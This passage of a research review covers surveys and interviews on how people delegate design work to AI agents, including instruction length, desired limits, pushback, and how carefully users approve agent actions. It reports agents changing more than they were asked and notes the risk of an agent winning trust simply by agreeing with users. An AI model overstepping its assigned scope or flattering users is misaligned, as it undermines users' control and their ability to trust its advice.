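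Neither company's models always follow its rules. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet fully do so. It measured 87% compliance for GPT-5.4 Thinking across the whole Model Spec, so the figure doesn't show how well the model decides when to ask.

Claude Code asks less on simple tasks, which is at least consistent with the constitution. OpenAI's main alternative to asking is for the agent to state its assumption and continue. Anthropic's figures can't be used to test this, because they include questions and interruptions but not stated assumptions. For example, an agent's report that it assumed nobody would need to reach the bolts wouldn't be counted as a question. Developers could also record these statements, how often users correct them, and how much work the agent then has to redo.

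## Interviews and surveys of people who delegate design work

Usage records show that experienced Claude Code users often turn approvals off, but not whether they would have kept them on if the agent had asked better questions. Researchers have also asked people directly what they want. Most respondents were software developers or other staff at large technology companies.

### Instructions for a colleague and for an AI system

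In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 software engineers, designers and researchers, who all already used research or coding agents extensively, to imagine that a new member was joining their team. Each participant chose a project that would take a few months, such as planning a home renovation or building a note-taking tool. They described it once for a human colleague and once for an AI system that could write code, search the internet and write documents. They had 20 minutes for each description.

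Participants' descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI system and 175 for the colleague. Petridis and colleagues compare the shorter descriptions to a compass, which gives a direction and leaves the route open, and the longer ones to railway tracks. Every participant specified the AI system's output in detail. Half also named the sources it should use, and about half said when it had to stop and check in. The designer planning the renovation listed the city's building and planning departments, the neighbourhood's historical records, and social media posts as sources. For a human expert, he would have kept only the first two paragraphs, which explained why he wanted the work done.

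Participants wrote longer instructions for an AI system than for a colleague, partly because they expected the system to take instructions literally and miss their point. One engineer worried that if he said "use a database", it would pick a sophisticated one that was hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple. Participants also expected the system to choose one direction when it was unsure and keep going. Apart from this distrust, they wrote more because they didn't think an AI system would mind reading it, whereas they kept instructions to colleagues short to avoid taking up too much of their attention.

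Detailed instructions can hide their purpose. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to keep a 30 mm cylinder clear above each bolt on the bracket but doesn't mention that the space is for a mechanic's wrench. The agent could follow the instruction exactly and still leave a bolt out of reach because a pipe in the engine room blocks the way to it. An agent that knew about the wrench would have a reason to look for obstacles.

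The participants generally explained why their project mattered, even to the AI system, but an agent might still give a long checklist more weight than a short statement of purpose. The study can't show how often that happens, because no AI system carried out the instructions. A user who always prescribes every step also never finds out whether the agent could have worked from the purpose alone.

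Participants didn't want to keep writing instructions this way. Some said that people often don't know clearly what they want at the start, and they hoped an AI system would question the request and object to flawed assumptions before starting work. They also wanted frequent chances to steer. One compared delegating a long task to commanding a Mars rover and waiting 18 minutes to learn whether he had pushed the wrong button.

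Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI system show a rough draft of the result, do a small test run of the whole process, and agree with the user on when to check in. A test run for the bracket could take a simplified version from the brief to a finished drawing. The engineer might discover on the first day that the agent can't open the engine maker's manual. Nobody has tested whether these steps would lead people to write shorter instructions.

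### What developers want help with in design

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, analysed a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers. It asked where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle. For design and planning, 223 developers gave usable answers. Three language models sorted the answers into themes, two researchers reviewed the themes, and the team turned them into descriptions of five systems:

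| What the system would do | Share who wanted it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Turn an agreed design into tasks, estimates and a schedule | 30.5% | Get approval for every change; don't assign work or message colleagues without permission |
| Propose alternative designs and compare their tradeoffs | 27.8% | Leave the final decision to people; don't invent requirements |
| Look for gaps and risks in a proposed design | 20.6% | Show the evidence for every criticism |
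| Recover the reasons for past decisions | 19.7% | Give a source for every answer; separate evidence from guesses |
| Draft design documents and diagrams | 15.2% | Don't silently assume missing requirements; let the author steer |

The most popular system would start work only after people had settled the design. The second most popular would help them explore options, but one developer said that "the end decision and plan should be my responsibility".

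Several of the limits concern the AI's guesses. For instance, the document-drafting system would label each input as supported, inferred or awaiting confirmation, much as Acker and Stergiou recommend for requirements. An engineer could then check what the agent inferred about wrench access without rechecking the bracket's load, which the brief supports.

The percentages measure how many developers wanted each system, but not how many insisted on each limit. The survey asked everyone to name something AI should not handle, which probably led some developers to name limits they would not have raised on their own. The survey is therefore better evidence of which limits developers have in mind than of how strongly they feel about them.

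Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that developers want AI to take over the work that surrounds their craft but not the craft itself, and they think better models alone are unlikely to move this boundary. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, gives some reason for doubt. It placed the answers of 448 developers on a five-level scale from no AI involvement to full automation. For design and planning, the median answer was the second level, where AI makes suggestions and the developer decides and does the work. For coding, testing and operations, it was the third, where AI does the work but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it.

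Developers with more AI experience accepted higher levels, which suggests that the boundary could move as more people get used to these tools. But enthusiasts may use AI more to begin with, so this doesn't prove that experience changes people's minds.

### Engineers outside software

There is less evidence about engineers who design physical things. The engineering firm Arup surveyed more than 5,000 architects, engineers and city planners in ten countries. According to Building Design+Construction's *U.S. leads the world in AI for the built environment* (2025), 36% used AI every day and 85% were excited about it. Neither figure shows which decisions they would hand over to AI.

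Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026) reports a survey of 402 engineering professionals and students, of whom 86% used AI and 6% trusted it without hesitation. According to Allwork.Space's summary (2026), most expected AI to take on repetitive and exploratory tasks while people kept authority over safety, compliance and final design decisions.

This is similar to what the Microsoft developers wanted. However, the survey comes from a calculator website, and its sample mixes students with working engineers. Trust "without hesitation" is also a strict standard, so the other 94% probably includes engineers who rely on AI every day but check its calculations, as they would a junior colleague's.

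### Wanting an AI system that disagrees

Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of a global technology company in July and August 2024 for *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?* (2026). Four were software engineers, and the others worked in areas such as design, data science and compliance. Each brought a problem from their own work to a prototype in which GPT-4 agents played a designer, an engineer and a machine-learning researcher, and a fourth agent summarised the discussion.

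The participants valued colleagues who challenged them, because the criticism improved their ideas. One said that talking to people who thought like her gave her validation but no insight. Several doubted that a language model would challenge them as colleagues did, and a designer wondered whether it would ever call something "a bad idea".

The prototype was a poor test of pushback because the researchers had told the agents to build on each other's replies, which minimized disagreement. The study shows that people say they want pushback, but not how they react when an AI system firmly tells them they are wrong.

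Participants trusted the agents most when a suggestion matched something they were already considering, so one risk is that an agent wins their trust simply by agreeing with them. When a suggestion was unfamiliar, they wanted a link to a source or an internal document, or an explanation of why it was better than the alternatives.

Respondents asked for both sources and explanations. Sources are probably safer, because they reduced reliance on wrong answers in Sunnie Kim's 2025 experiment, while explanations increased it. An agent that objects to a bracket should therefore cite the manual page that gives the clearance.

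Participants also worried that such tools would lead them to talk less with colleagues. A data scientist said her teammates would lose a chance to show their value and wouldn't see how an idea had developed. A compliance manager consulted other departments partly because people are more likely to follow a decision they helped to make, and consulting a simulated colleague would not have this effect. By contrast, some participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues liked not having to manage a relationship with an AI system.

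Many participants in Adavi and colleagues' study would have used the tool to prepare for conversations with people. One software engineer wanted to rehearse the questions she might face in a strict security review. In the bracket example, a simulated mechanic could help the engineer prepare questions for the real mechanic, who knows where the pipes run.

### More control with fewer interruptions

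People want control over an agent without constantly supervising it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. One respondent wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, change or delete, but "without having to supervise every action".

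People's reasons for stepping in suggest a way to reduce this conflict. The most common was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). About half stepped in because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, or had changed more than they asked. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. A prompt to approve a single command does little to correct a misunderstood task. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, carry out low-risk actions without asking, and stop for risky ones. They haven't tested whether this leads to better decisions.

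The right number of check-ins also depends on the person. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained only 2%. Much of the rest may come from developers trusting agents with different activities. For example, one may delegate testing but not planning, while another does the reverse. An agent could ask early on what someone wants to hear about and how often.

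Pushback can also conflict with control. Some of the Microsoft developers wanted a tool for exploring early ideas, but only if it never added unsolicited options while they were thinking. Yet critical colleagues are often useful because they raise objections nobody asked for. An agent that leaves the decision to the engineer can still be a nuisance if it objects at the wrong moment.

### Why people may not act on their wishes

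Asking people to choose between two imaginary agents would reveal more than a survey in which they can ask for both more control and fewer interruptions. Suppose the first agent stops to ask for help three times a day and makes one expensive mistake a month, while the second stops 15 times a day and makes one every three months. Over a month of 20 working days, the second agent stops 240 more times and avoids two thirds of a mistake, which is 360 extra stops for each mistake avoided. If each stop takes two minutes of an engineer's time, avoiding one mistake takes 12 hours. An engineer who still prefers the second agent presumably considers a mistake worse than losing 12 hours.

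People can also ask for more oversight than they exercise. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so.

These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is, because people were counted if they approved just one of seven types of action without close review, and a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar command. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. More worryingly, 70% of people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents had approved something without close review, compared with 43% of people who didn't know of any. The difference remained after the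 researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Time pressure is one likely reason. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, developers were more willing to let AI decide without their approval on tasks they found demanding. An engineer who insists on making every final decision may therefore leave some of them to the AI in a busy week.

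People can also misjudge how well a tool works for them. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer with the tools. The approval habits in Wu and colleagues' survey are self-reported too, so usage records would be a better guide to how carefully people check.

Some of these wishes may already be out of date. Adavi and colleagues' participants were reacting to GPT-4, and those who wrote the long instructions had models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 in mind. As models improve, people may loosen the limits they set because they distrust a model's judgment.

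Developers may continue to limit what they delegate even as models improve, because they are still responsible for the result. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI do the work, even if they welcomed its suggestions. One explained that approving a piece of code "puts my name on it".
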